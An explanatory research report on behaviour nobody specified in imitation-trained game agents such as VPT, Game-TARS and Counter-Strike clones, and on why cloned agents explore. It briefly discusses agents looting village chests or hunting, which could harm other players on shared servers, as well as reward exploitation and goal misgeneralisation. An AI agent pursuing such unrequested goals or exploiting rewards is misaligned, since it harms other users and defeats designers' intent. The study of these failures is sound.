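# Behaviour nobody specified in game agents trained on human play, and how to detect it

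## What is an imitation-trained game agent, and when is its behaviour unspecified?

An imitation-trained game agent is a program that plays a video game by predicting what a human player would do next. It learns from recordings of people playing which key presses and mouse movements follow from what is on the screen. Researchers have built such agents for shooting games, for Minecraft and, more recently, for hundreds of games at once. The agents also do things that nobody asked for. For example, one that starts alone in a new Minecraft world may hunt animals or search a village's chests. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what anyone had specified, which is hard to determine for these agents.

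### Learning to act by copying

A demonstration is a recording of the screen images, key presses and mouse movements as a person plays. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here it is a neural network that takes what the agent has seen so far and gives a probability to each possible action. Behavioural cloning means training the policy on demonstrations by supervised learning, much as one trains a network to label photographs. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, did this for a shooting game with 95 hours of other people's matches. They explain that the network has the right answer at every step, so it need not find a strategy by trial and error. However, a clone can hardly play better than the people it copies, and its small errors can add up until it reaches a situation that no demonstrator was ever in.

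For a recording of T time steps, training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σ −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here o_t is the screen at time t, a_t is the action the player took, and π_θ is the probability the policy gave to that action. The term −log π_θ is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards zero.

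Suppose that at one point in the game, 70 players in 100 turn towards a tree and 30 turn towards a village. Under this formula, the average loss is −0.7 log π(tree) − 0.3 log π(village), which is lowest (about 0.61, with natural logarithms) when the policy also picks the tree 70% of the time and the village 30%. A policy that picks the tree 99% of the time would be better at gathering wood, but its loss is about 1.39, more than twice as high. In general, the average loss equals the unpredictability of the human choices plus a gap that is zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the human ones.

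So the loss is lowest for a policy that reproduces the full range of human play, including detours, as often as they occur in the data. The loss does not refer to wood, winning or any task. Earlier frames help the network infer what a player is doing, since someone who has been chopping a tree will probably keep chopping. But the data does not record the player's purpose, only its effects on the screen.

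### VPT, step by step

Much of the open evidence on unrequested behaviour comes from Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. In its survival mode, a player begins with nothing. The player hits a tree for a few seconds to get a log, turns logs into planks, and turns planks into a crafting table, which is used to make tools from wood, then stone, then iron and finally diamond. Animals provide food, and zombies come out at night. The world also has scattered villages, where villagers (characters run by the computer) live and trade, and where chests sometimes hold rare items. Players don't have to do any of this in a set order, and two competent players may spend the same hour in entirely different ways.

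*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human players, using the many Minecraft videos online. These videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The team worked around this in four steps.

1. They paid contractors to play with software that logged every key and mouse movement. At first the only direction was to play survival mode "like you normally would"; later the team also set tasks such as collecting wood. The set used for the next step came to 1,962 hours.
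2. On these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers actions from video. It sees 128 frames at a time, including frames that come after the action in question, which makes the job fairly easy: if the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left. On recordings held back from training it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They gathered about 270,000 hours of video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and filtered them down to about 70,000.
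4. The inverse dynamics model labelled those 70,000 hours with inferred actions, and the team cloned a policy of half a billion weights from the result. Unlike the labelling network, the policy sees only the past, because it has to act before the future arrives.

The finished policy, which the team called the foundation model, is a pre-trained agent, meaning that it has been trained to imitate a large, mixed body of human play but has had no specialised training. It chooses an action 20 times a second, or 72,000 times in an hour's run. It has no input for specifying a task and simply plays once the game starts.

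The filter in the third step selected footage by format. It kept only survival mode and removed footage with channel logos or the player's face in a corner. The team did not screen the videos for what the players were doing, except to delete null actions, the time steps in which a player presses no key and leaves the mouse alone. The training set therefore included whatever else people do in Minecraft when they play for themselves.

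Further training, or fine-tuning, then narrows the agent's behaviour. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned on narrower demonstrations, either some 3,000 hours from the opening minutes of new games or about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. They also tried rewarding the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with a penalty for straying from its pre-trained behaviour. In experiments with instructions, they also gave the policy the videos' spoken captions, but this made it only weakly steerable.

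### How such agents are built now

Researchers still use VPT's recipe. For *MOBA-VL* (2026), which includes an agent for the mobile game Honor of Kings, they trained an inverse dynamics model on about 1,000 minutes of recorded play and used it to label about 24 hours of livestreams. Other teams have changed the source of the actions, or what the policy receives besides the picture.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos from streamers who display a small image of their controller with the pressed buttons lit up. A vision network reads the buttons off that image. *Cortex* (2026) points out that calling these labels the output of an inverse dynamics model is therefore a mistake. The data cover 40,000 hours and more than 1,000 games. NitroGen takes in a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions. Like the bare VPT policy, it has no language input and so cannot be given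 a request. Its memory is even shorter than VPT's, whereas P2P, another recent clone that *Cortex* describes, uses a history of 200 frames.

For *Game-TARS* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team took a model that already handled images and text and trained it further on more than 20,000 hours of keyboard-and-mouse play. Some of the players spoke their thoughts aloud, and the team added explicit task instructions in a later stage. For *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly trained a small Gemini model on human play, then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks whose completion a program could check. The SIMA team collected human play in two main ways. Either a person played freely and described the actions afterwards, or a second person watched and gave live instructions for the player to follow. The team notes that labels written in hindsight have no causal link to what the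 player intended. A stretch of play labelled "gather wood" may well include a detour that the label leaves out, and an agent trained to imitate that play learns the detour too.

By 2026, developers commonly trained agents by imitation first, then with instructions or reward. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a Minecraft agent, was trained first on general knowledge of the game, then by imitation, and then by reinforcement learning. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent named Gamer that was trained on about 2,400 hours of mixed play, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play, and finally with rewards that the game environment verified.

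The teams that built these large agents all deliberately addressed inaction. Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which at least half the time steps contained some input. The Game-TARS team objected to VPT's deletion of all null actions, since waiting is sometimes the right move, and instead halved an action's weight in the loss each time it repeated. The SIMA team added null actions to some examples so that the agent would stand still once it had finished. Teams can therefore specify behaviour by editing the data when they have noticed a problem, but these reports describe no such treatment of hunting or looting.

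### Unspecified by what?

If an agent opens a chest in a village, we might look in three places to find out whether anybody specified this behaviour.

The most obvious specification is the instruction. If the user typed "gather wood", opening the chest was not part of it. But the bare VPT policy and NitroGen receive no instruction, so by this standard everything they do would be unspecified, which is not much help. The specification could instead be the reward, which may be given for logs and planks but not for visiting villages, but a purely cloned agent has no reward either. The training data do include opening chests, because players do it all the time. If the data are the specification, the agent did what it should.

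That last conclusion is too broad, because it would count every habit of every player in the videos as something the designers asked for. It is more useful to compare behaviour with the designers' stated aim than with the data. The literature has no settled term for behaviour that is unspecified in this sense, so this report uses *side-behaviour* to mean something an agent does repeatedly that its instruction, its reward and its designers' stated aim did not call for. The definition requires repetition because a policy that draws 72,000 actions an hour from a probability distribution will do all sorts of things once.

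The definition is hardest to apply to the bare pre-trained agent. Baker and colleagues aimed to copy the distribution of human play, and looting is arguably part of that distribution. But they wanted the copy as a starting point for other tasks, and no particular raid served that aim. The definition applies more clearly once someone gives the agent a task and it keeps raiding.

The data still matter because they separate two kinds of side-behaviour. Some, such as the looting, are faithful copies of what people do. Others, such as standing idle for far longer than any player would, appear in the agent but hardly at all in people. Copying people more accurately would fix the idleness but not the looting.

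An agent can copy human players faithfully and still do something nobody wanted it to do, because the players were pursuing their own purposes in their own worlds. VPT's designers preferred single-player footage and rejected videos whose title or description contained the word "multiplayer". Emptying a village chest in a private world takes nothing from anybody, but an agent that does the same while fetching wood for a user on a shared server can take things from other players. Baker and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem when they noted that if people in the videos spelled out offensive messages in blocks, the model could learn to do so too, though they expected this to be too rare for the model to reproduce.

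### Neighbouring ideas

A side effect is a change, beyond the task itself, that an agent leaves in the game world. When the woodcutting agent stops to loot a chest, taking the items is the side-behaviour and the empty chest is the side effect. Either can occur without the other. Standing still in a field can be a side-behaviour without changing the game world. An agent that climbs a cliff by jumping and placing blocks under its feet, as VPT learned to do, leaves a pillar of dirt even if the task required the climb.

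Plain incompetence is a lack of skill. After reinforcement learning, the version of VPT that started directly from the foundation model could mine iron ore and build a furnace, but it failed to smelt an iron ingot. Nobody wanted that failure, but the agent was not pursuing something else instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls such incompetence capability misgeneralisation when it appears in situations unlike the training data. Incompetence can be hard to tell apart from unspecified behaviour in a single recording. An agent that hits a villager may have a habit of attacking villagers, or it may have been aiming at a zombie.

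An agent can exploit a reward only if the reward is given for the wrong thing. If a designer wanted a diamond pickaxe but rewarded every log without limit, an agent could score highly by felling trees for the whole ten minutes. VPT prevented this by rewarding only a set quantity of each item, such as eight logs. A purely cloned agent cannot exploit a reward, because it is trained without one.

Of the related problems, goal misgeneralisation is the one people most easily confuse with side-behaviour. An agent with a misgeneralised goal competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, and this can happen even when the reward was correct. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game that rewarded the agent only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level.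 When the researchers moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but missed the coin and ran to the end. More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can also occur together.

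A Minecraft counterpart would be an agent rewarded for collecting wood in worlds where the trees always grew beside a village. In a world with a village in the desert and a forest behind it, the agent would walk expertly to the village and stay there. VPT's looting fits this pattern less neatly, because it happened in ordinary survival worlds much like those in the videos, and cloning had not given the agent an intended goal that it could fail to pursue. The agent may be pursuing chests, or it may only be doing what players tend to do when they see a village. To find out which, someone would have to move the chests and see whether the agent goes after them.

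## What have these agents done that nobody asked for?

The bare VPT policy has the longest record of unprompted behaviour. Baker and colleagues put it into new survival worlds with no task and let it play for 60 minutes at a time. To measure its progress, they averaged across 2,500 such runs, or more than 100 days of continuous play. However, they did not measure most of what it did unprompted.

### VPT with nothing to do

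The team counted the dirt, gravel and sand the policy dug up, the logs, planks and crafting tables it collected or made, and the total number of items it crafted. The policy rarely crafted, making 0.19 crafting tables per 60-minute run. Proficient contractors made 5.44 in the same time, nearly 29 times as many.

In theory, a perfect clone would craft as often as the players in its training videos. Those players were not the contractors, and people who film beginners' guides may craft less. Still, the gap is large enough that we can't infer how often the policy hunts from how often people hunt.

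Baker and colleagues list the other behaviours without numbers, alongside sample videos. The policy picked flowers and made dyes from them, killed zombies, hunted wild animals, and gathered and ate berries and mushrooms. It found villages and took rare items from their chests. It also swam, crossed rough ground and climbed by stacking blocks under itself.

The list is good evidence that the policy can do these things in an ordinary world without prompting, but it doesn't show how often they happened. If the sightings came from the same 2,500 runs, a behaviour that occurred in one run in 100 would have appeared about 25 times, which is enough for a few clips and a mention in a paper. A behaviour that occurred in every run could get the same mention. The list is therefore no evidence that hunting was more common than making dye, or that either happened in most runs.

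The team listed sightings of village raids but did not count them, so the list doesn't show whether more footage makes a policy raid more. For crafting tables, they could see that the ability to make one began to appear only with more than 5,000 hours of footage, in a series of mostly smaller policies. They could also see that the full-sized policy's gathering and crafting stopped improving about a third of the way through training.

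Fighting and foraging help a player stay alive, so they are part of competent survival play. To make dye, the policy has to pick a flower, open the crafting screen, move the flower into the grid with the mouse and take out the result. But dye is no use as food or as a weapon, and it isn't a step towards a diamond pickaxe. People make it because they like coloured things, so it is the clearest sign on the list that the policy had learned what players do for their own amusement as well as what they do to get ahead.

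### Copied habits in Counter-Strike

Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent copied the pause that human players make in the middle of a long turn. A person who turns a long way in a shooting game runs out of mouse pad and has to lift the mouse and put it down again, which stops the view for a moment. The agent has no mouse pad, and it could turn without a break because it chooses a change of view 16 times a second.

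The version trained only on other people's public matches also had what Pearce and Zhu call "playful quirks". It sometimes fired at the chickens that wander around the map, and it sometimes "bunnyhopped", hopping along instead of running. Deathmatch, the mode it played, rewards players for eliminating opponents, not chickens. The agent shot at them even though Pearce and Zhu had selected the data to reduce idle play. Their recording script tried to follow whichever player was doing best on the server, and for this version they removed some of the stretches in which the player made no kill.

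Pearce and Zhu noticed this behaviour while testing and report no counts of chickens or pauses. They did measure where the agent went, by letting it play for 100 minutes and recording how long it spent in each square of a 60 by 60 grid laid over the map. They compared the result with human play using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map of time spent into the other. Work here means the share of time moved multiplied by how far it has to move. A distance of zero means the two maps are identical.

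An agent trained on all the public matches was at a distance of 0.447 from the players in those matches. The game's built-in bot, which copies nobody, was 0.624 from the same players, so the agent was clearly closer, though not overwhelmingly so. The result is stronger for an agent fine-tuned on recordings of one expert, which was 0.349 from the expert's own map, compared with 0.643 for the bot. The distance between the expert and the public players was about 0.97, so their routes were easy to tell apart. Each agent was closer to the people it had been trained on last.

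Whether these behaviours count as unrequested depends on what the agent is for. Pearce and Zhu wanted an agent that plays in a humanlike way and is fun to play against, and they list its pauses and its behaviour towards chickens among its humanlike traits. For their purpose, a mouse-pad pause is closer to a success than to a side-behaviour, though it is a defect for someone who only wants the agent to win matches.

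### Copied play styles in Doom

In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2023) set out to copy individual players in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom II. They recorded 41 matches among ten people in an arena where most deaths occur in the centre, which has the best armour near a pool of lava. They then trained a separate clone on each of the three players with the highest win rates.

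One of these players kept mostly to the edges, and so did the clone. Another rushed for the centre, and that player's clone spent more of its time there. The team judged this by comparing heat maps of the players' routes with those from one 60-minute game per clone. Average deaths in shorter matches point the same way. The cautious player died 7.9 times per match and the clone 7.6, while the aggressive player died 11.1 times and the clone 10.9. The clones got only about half as many kills as their players. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the people fought each other and the clones fought bots, but they suggest that the clones copied style better than skill.

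A clone that behaves like its player has not necessarily copied that behaviour. Spick and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning, without human recordings, and those agents headed for the centre too and used its pillars as cover. So the aggressive clone may resemble its player partly because rushing the centre is a good way to win. The cautious clone is better evidence of copying, since it avoided the centre while the agents trained by reinforcement learning went towards it. That evidence is still uncertain, because the clones sometimes got stuck against the arena's outer walls, which also kept them out of the centre.

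How the agents moved the camera is harder to explain by what helps them win. The team measured how fast the view turned from frame to frame and compared the distributions of speeds, again using a measure of the distance between them. The distance from the human players was 0.021 for the imitation-trained agent and 0.141 for the reward-trained agent. People mostly turn slowly or not at all, whereas the reward-trained agents often turned at the highest speed they were allowed, which helps with aiming. The imitation-trained agent turned gently because people do, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

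### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Newer agents play many more games, but their developers have published fewer observations of this sort. The most useful come from *Game-TARS*, because its agent receives written instructions, so it is clear what it was asked to do.

Its developers describe two habits left over from pre-training. The agent may press the space bar to jump even when the instructions name the up arrow, because the space bar is the jump key in most of the games it has seen. It also keeps pressing common keys such as W, which usually means "walk forward", whatever is on the screen. The developers give no count of either habit. To correct these habits, they shuffled the keys at random in the fine-tuning data and stated the new assignment in the instructions, so that the agent had to read the instructions to know which key did what.

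The team did measure a related habit, repeating the previous action. More than 90% of the actions in their recordings are the same as the one before, so an agent can predict most of them correctly by repeating the previous one. They tested two versions of the agent on 1,000 recorded stretches of play with over 100,000 steps. The version trained with the ordinary loss was right 59% of the time overall, but only 12% of the time on steps where the action changed. The version trained with less weight on repeated actions was right 47% of the time overall and 39% of the time on those steps.

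This test measured the agent's predictions on recorded play, not its behaviour in the game. Results in live Minecraft tasks were more mixed. The reweighted version took fewer steps in combat (247 instead of 305) and in menus (164 instead of 244), and the team reports that it got stuck in fewer loops. But it took slightly more steps in tasks that involved moving around and handling objects (172 instead of 168).

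When the team made the agent write out its reasoning before every action, the agent sometimes stopped early because it wrongly concluded that it had reached a goal. Its Doom score fell from 13.2 with no written reasoning to 7.2 with constant reasoning. The team attributes the fall partly to this mistake, although the delay from so much writing also hurt the score. They don't say how often the agent stopped early. It isn't obvious that any player taught it this mistake, since the mistake occurs in text the agent writes to itself.

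Other surprises were more welcome. In Doom, which the team used to test the agent on unfamiliar games, it peeked around corners and dodged projectiles. The developers noticed this when they looked through its play, but again don't say how often it happened. The agent presumably learned these tactics from other games, since its training data included shooting games.

*Lumine* (2025), from the same company, describes an agent trained on 1,731 hours of human play of the fantasy game Genshin Impact. During training, the agent first learned to interact with objects, then to handle basic combat and use menus, and finally to understand the game's own mechanisms and find its way around. Nobody had arranged the training in that order or labelled the footage with these abilities. But the developers hoped for all of them, so they are unspecified only in the weak sense that no instruction or reward named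 them.

Magne and colleagues report only task completion for NitroGen. They ran the agent five times on each of 30 tasks across ten games, had people judge whether each of the 150 attempts succeeded, and published a completion rate for each game. The one unwanted behaviour they mention is an excess of null actions, which they dealt with by filtering the data.

Other recent results take much the same form. In a 2026 survey of the field, Luo and colleagues report that training raised the agent Gamer's success at the milestones of two unfamiliar side quests, from 34.4% to 80.0% on one and from 47.9% to 83.6% on the other. These gains are large, but a milestone rate leaves out everything the agent did between milestones. If two agents fetch the same log and one of them kills a cow on the way, both get full marks. If the evaluators also record the number of steps, as the Game-TARS team did, the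 agent that killed the cow will look a little slow, but the step count won't show why.

### Habits, skills, waste and damage

The table sorts the main cases by the effect each had in the setting where developers saw it. "Noticed" means the developers described the behaviour but did not say how often it happened.

| Effect | Behaviour | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless habit | Making dye from flowers | VPT | Noticed |
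| Harmless habit | Firing at chickens, bunnyhopping | Counter-Strike agent | Noticed |
| Useful skill | Killing zombies, foraging, climbing on stacked blocks | VPT | Noticed |
| Useful skill | Peeking around corners, dodging | Game-TARS | Noticed |
| Useful skill | Keeping away from the dangerous centre | Clone of one Doom player | One 60-minute game; deaths averaged over matches |
| Wasted effort | Pausing in the middle of a turn | Counter-Strike agent | Noticed |
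| Wasted effort | Pressing the usual key instead of the one named | Game-TARS | Noticed |
| Wasted effort | Repeating the previous action | Game-TARS with the ordinary loss | Measured on over 100,000 recorded steps |
| Possible damage | Taking items from village chests, hunting animals | VPT | Noticed |

Some of these behaviours would be classified differently in another setting. Shooting at a chicken is harmless unless it reveals the shooter's position to an opponent. Hunting, like looting, can harm other players on a shared server, where the cow may be someone's livestock. The Doom clone's caution kept it alive but reduced its kills, so a team that needed an attacker would consider that caution wasted effort.

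The last row is marked "possible" because none of these observations includes a documented loss to anyone. The agents played by themselves, against bots, or in matches where the aim was to shoot the other players. Village raids deserve the most attention, partly because a version of VPT fine-tuned to build houses carried out more of them. Attacks on villagers would be clearer damage, but the evidence for them comes from situations researchers staged.

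The table also has few examples of damage or dull behaviour, because developers mostly publish observations that are impressive or that describe problems they have fixed. Baker and colleagues' list, which runs from crafting sticks to raiding chests, appears in a passage about how much their policy had learned. They don't present any of it as a problem. Developers reported the space-bar habit and NitroGen's null actions to explain why they changed their training. A behaviour that is neither impressive nor bad for the score, such as killing a passing sheep, has no natural place in such a paper.

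Videos have the same bias. For their first demonstration clips, Pearce and Zhu ran their best agent for five minutes in each setting and picked the minute that best showed its skill. They disclosed this and also published longer unedited footage and examples of common failures, which is more than most teams describe doing. A viewer who saw only the chosen minutes would get a poor idea of how the agent spends its time.

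So if a newer agent's report doesn't mention looting, that is very weak evidence that the agent doesn't loot. The trained models for VPT, NitroGen and the Counter-Strike agent have all been released, so anyone with a suitable computer can run them and count how often a behaviour occurs, instead of relying on the reports.

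## Why do they explore when nothing rewards exploration?

An agent rewarded only for finding a diamond will almost never find one by pressing random keys, so researchers who train agents by reward often have to add a curiosity bonus, a small extra reward for reaching something new. In one common version, the bonus is the error a network makes when predicting the output of a second, fixed network from what the agent observes. The error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the agent returns to them. Behavioural cloning has no such bonus, yet VPT's pre-trained policy travelled far enough to find villages.

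There are three plausible explanations, and they predict different things.

- **Copied searching.** People look around for things, so the recordings contain searching and the agent reproduces it. If so, the agent should explore about as much as its demonstrators, and an agent trained on people who never search should hardly explore at all.
- **Hidden knowledge.** Demonstrators often act on something the agent cannot see, such as a village they remember or a plan to build a farm. The agent can only choose among their destinations as often as they did, and the resulting path looks like a search. In that case it should explore more than its demonstrators, even if they never searched.
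- **Learned search.** A policy with memory, trained on records of someone finding things out, may learn a procedure: try a place, keep track of what was there, and choose the next place accordingly. Its exploration should then change when its findings change.

An agent's exploration can have all three causes at once.

### Copying people who search

The most detailed measurements come from simulated houses, not games. For *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022), researchers paid people online to steer a virtual robot through scanned houses until they found an object such as a chair. The players saw only the robot's view and had no map, so they had to search. The researchers collected 80,000 recordings of these searches. For comparison, a program that had the map generated 114,000 recordings of the shortest path to the object. People averaged 243 steps and the program averaged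 67.

The team cloned policies from both kinds of recording and examined 300 runs per method in unfamiliar houses. They also examined an agent trained with rewards, including one for exploring. The first two rows of the table give percentages of the house, and the rest give the rate of each behaviour as a percentage.

| | People | Clone of people | Clone of shortest paths | Reward-trained agent |
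|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area visited | 15.4 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Area seen | 70.3 | 72.1 | 31.2 | 66.6 |
| Peeking into rooms | 13.8 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Turning on the spot to look round | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Searching exhaustively | 52.1 | 55.3 | 10.1 | 49.0 |
| Heading straight for the object once seen | 23.6 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Imitation of how people search explains most of the results in this table. The agent trained to copy people explored, while the one trained to copy shortest paths barely did. The agent that copied people even visited more of the house than the agent rewarded for exploring. It also picked up people's habit of standing around and looking about, which has no obvious benefit.

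However, the clone visited more of the house than the people did. Hidden knowledge probably doesn't explain this, since the people didn't know where the object was either. A simpler explanation is that the clone often failed to find the object, and an unsuccessful run can last up to 500 steps. The best version succeeded in 35.4% of runs, compared with 93.7% for people. So we can't treat high coverage as a sign of curiosity without also checking how often the agent succeeds.

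How the demonstrators search also seems to matter. *PIRLNav* (2023) compares clones of people with clones of a program that explores by heading for the edge of the area it has seen. The clones of people did better and were better starting points for reward training. The clones of the program stopped improving once they had more than 70,000 recordings.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, varied how much the demonstrators searched in a simple video game where a mouse has to reach cheese in a maze. One group of players saw the whole maze from above. The other saw only the squares around the mouse, so they had to explore, and took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for the first group. The clones of both groups saw the whole maze.

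Both clones did well on the 200 mazes in the training data. On new mazes, the clone of the players with the restricted view kept improving during training, while the clone of the fully informed players got slightly worse. The first clone had more steps to learn from, so in a comparison on 100 mazes the team matched the total number of steps by giving the clone of the fully informed players 4,600 recordings instead of 2,000. That clone still did worse on new mazes.

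They also derive an upper limit on how far a clone falls short of the best possible play on new tasks. One term in that limit grows with √(I/m), where I is how much task-specific information influences the demonstrator's choices and m is the number of training tasks. Halving I therefore reduces this term by as much as doubling m. Intuitively, a way of looking for cheese is useful in every maze, unlike a route through one particular maze, such as "left, left, up".

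This experiment shows that a clone of demonstrators who search learns something it can use elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how the clones moved, because the team reports the clones' scores but not their path lengths. In theory, a clone of the players with the restricted view should take wrong turns even when the cheese is visible, because those wrong turns are in the data.

### Copying people who know more than the agent

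In the maze experiment, the clone saw more than some of its demonstrators, but a clone trained on videos of people playing usually sees less than the players did.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two closed doors, with an equal chance of either. Of the people who record demonstrations, 70% know which door it is, perhaps because they have played this level before, and they open it straight away. The other 30% don't know and try a door at random. Anyone who finds an empty room goes to the other door. The demonstrators therefore open the wrong door first in

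0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of games.

The clone sees the same two closed doors at the start of every game. In the recordings, people opened the left door first in half the games and the right door first in the other half, so the loss is lowest when the clone gives each door a probability of 50%. It therefore opens the wrong door first in 50% of games, more than three times as often as the people it copied. When it finds an empty room, it turns back and opens the other door, because everyone in the recordings who found an empty room did the same. The clone opens an average of 1.5 doors per game, compared with 1.15 for the people.

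The clone chooses each door exactly as often as the players did, but it could not learn to match the door to the prize, because that depended on what the players knew. This makes it look more curious than they were. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same even split between doors.

More generally, if a share k of the demonstrators know where the prize is, the demonstrators as a group open the wrong door first in (1 − k)/2 of games. The clone does so in half of games, which is 1/(1 − k) times as often. If no demonstrator knows, the two rates are equal. If they all know, they never open the wrong door, but the clone still does so half the time and has no recording of what to do next.

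*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to imitate a program that had access to the position of every object in a simulated house and took the shortest path to the target. The agent received only camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". In unfamiliar houses, it found the target in 57.0% of runs and visited 51.5% of the rooms. It peeked into rooms and retraced its steps, though the program did neither.

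A plausible reason is that the recordings start in all parts of a house, so many of them show the program leaving a room that doesn't contain the target. A clone that has wandered into the wrong room is in a similar position, so its most likely next action is to leave. If this happens several times in a row, the result is a search, even though none of the recorded journeys was one.

Ehsani and colleagues also trained a clone to imitate a program that explored until the target came into view. This clone succeeded less often (46.5%) and visited 47.7% of the rooms. In their setting, clones did not need demonstrations of searching in order to explore, and using such demonstrations did not improve results.

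This result is hard to reconcile with *Habitat-Web*, where an agent trained to imitate shortest paths visited 4.2% of the house and found the object in only 4.4% of runs. *HM3D-OVON* (2024) directly contradicts *SPOC*. In three of its four comparisons, agents trained to imitate an exploring program succeeded more often than agents trained to imitate shortest paths, by 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

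Ehsani and colleagues suspect that earlier studies used too few houses. When they cut the number from 10,000 to 100 and kept the number of recordings the same, success fell from 57.0% to 43.5%. But the clone trained on 100 houses still visited 53.6% of the rooms, so a shortage of houses explains failure to find the target better than it explains failure to explore. *HM3D-OVON* points instead to its more complex buildings and to a difference in how the exploring programs worked. Hidden knowledge can make a clone explore but doesn't always, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible because the studies also used different networks.

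The idea is plausible for Minecraft because players act on what they remember. Someone who saw a village ten minutes ago may walk straight back to it. The recording shows a long walk that ends at a village, and a clone that no longer has the earlier sighting in memory can learn only the long walk. Baker and colleagues make the related point that cloning needs so much data because the policy has to infer the player's intent from past frames alone. But nobody recorded what the players in the training videos knew, so we can't tell how much of VPT's wandering comes from this.

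### When an agent's own choices count as evidence

Memory should help with hidden knowledge, since what an agent has already seen may reveal what it needs to know. But a clone's memory also contains its own behaviour, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that this can mislead it.

In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained on recordings of an expert who always knows which box holds the prize, and it learns to predict both the expert's choice and the contents. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. The expert's choice was evidence about the contents because the expert knew them, but the model wrongly treats its own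 choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The same thing happens in the two-door game. In 85% of the recorded games, people find the prize behind the first door they open. A model that treats its own choice like theirs would therefore predict a prize 85% of the time and be right 50% of the time.

In both games the error disappears as soon as the door or box is open, but it lasts longer when each result is only a hint. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A slightly unreliable expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

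Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. We can then compare the possibility that arm 3 is the best arm with the possibility that arm 1 is.

- An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best (60% against 10%).
- A pull of arm 3 would be a third as likely to pay nothing if it were the best (25% against 75%).

If the model counts both facts, each failed pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by 6 × 1/3 = 2. After five failures in a row, the odds have grown 32-fold. If the model counts only the result, each failure correctly cuts the odds to a third.

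Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, one run pulled arm 3, a wrong arm, in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. Another mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and only one settled on the best arm. When the model did not count its choices, all three runs tried several arms and ended mostly on the best one. Six short runs can only illustrate the problem, but the calculation above shows why the agent gets stuck.

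Their remedy is to treat the agent's past actions as interventions, meaning events that someone set from outside and that therefore carry no information about what came before them. They write the policy as

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t),

where "do" marks the actions as interventions, while the observations still count as evidence. In practice, the agent draws a guess about the hidden fact according to how probable each possibility currently is, does what the expert would do if the guess were true, and then updates the probabilities from the result alone. This method is known as Thompson sampling, and it explores because the guesses vary until the evidence settles the matter.

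Ortega and colleagues propose training a network to do this by counterfactual teaching. The agent acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done in its place. The loss depends on the probability the agent gave to the expert's action. The agent's own action stays in its memory, and because the agent chose it without knowing the hidden fact, the network learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about that fact.

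This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does, which a collection of videos cannot provide. If the agent goes left where the recorded player went right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording of someone who went left doesn't help, because that player may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues left training from demonstrations alone as an open problem and note that a larger dataset would not solve it. They expect the effect to be negligible where the observations reveal the hidden fact.

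By this argument, a game agent should persist more than it searches. VPT's policy receives frames and not its own past key presses, but the frames show where it has been going. If it happens to walk north for a while, its recent frames look like those of a player with a reason to go north, which makes it more likely to keep walking north. This would look like a purposeful expedition, and it could take the agent a long way without the agent ever using anything it found. This is an inference from the argument, and nobody has measured it in VPT.

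### Learning how to search

The idea that cloning could teach a search procedure goes back to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The team at DeepMind trained ordinary reward-learning agents on many different tasks and saved each agent's whole training history, from its first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a single network to predict the next action in these histories from a long record of the learner's earlier observations, actions and rewards.

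The network is trained with the same loss as in behavioural cloning, but on recordings of an agent getting better at a task. To predict what a half-trained agent will do next, the network has to take into account what that agent has already tried and what worked. A network that does this well can then improve at a new task without any change to its weights, because it predicts each action from a record of its own attempts.

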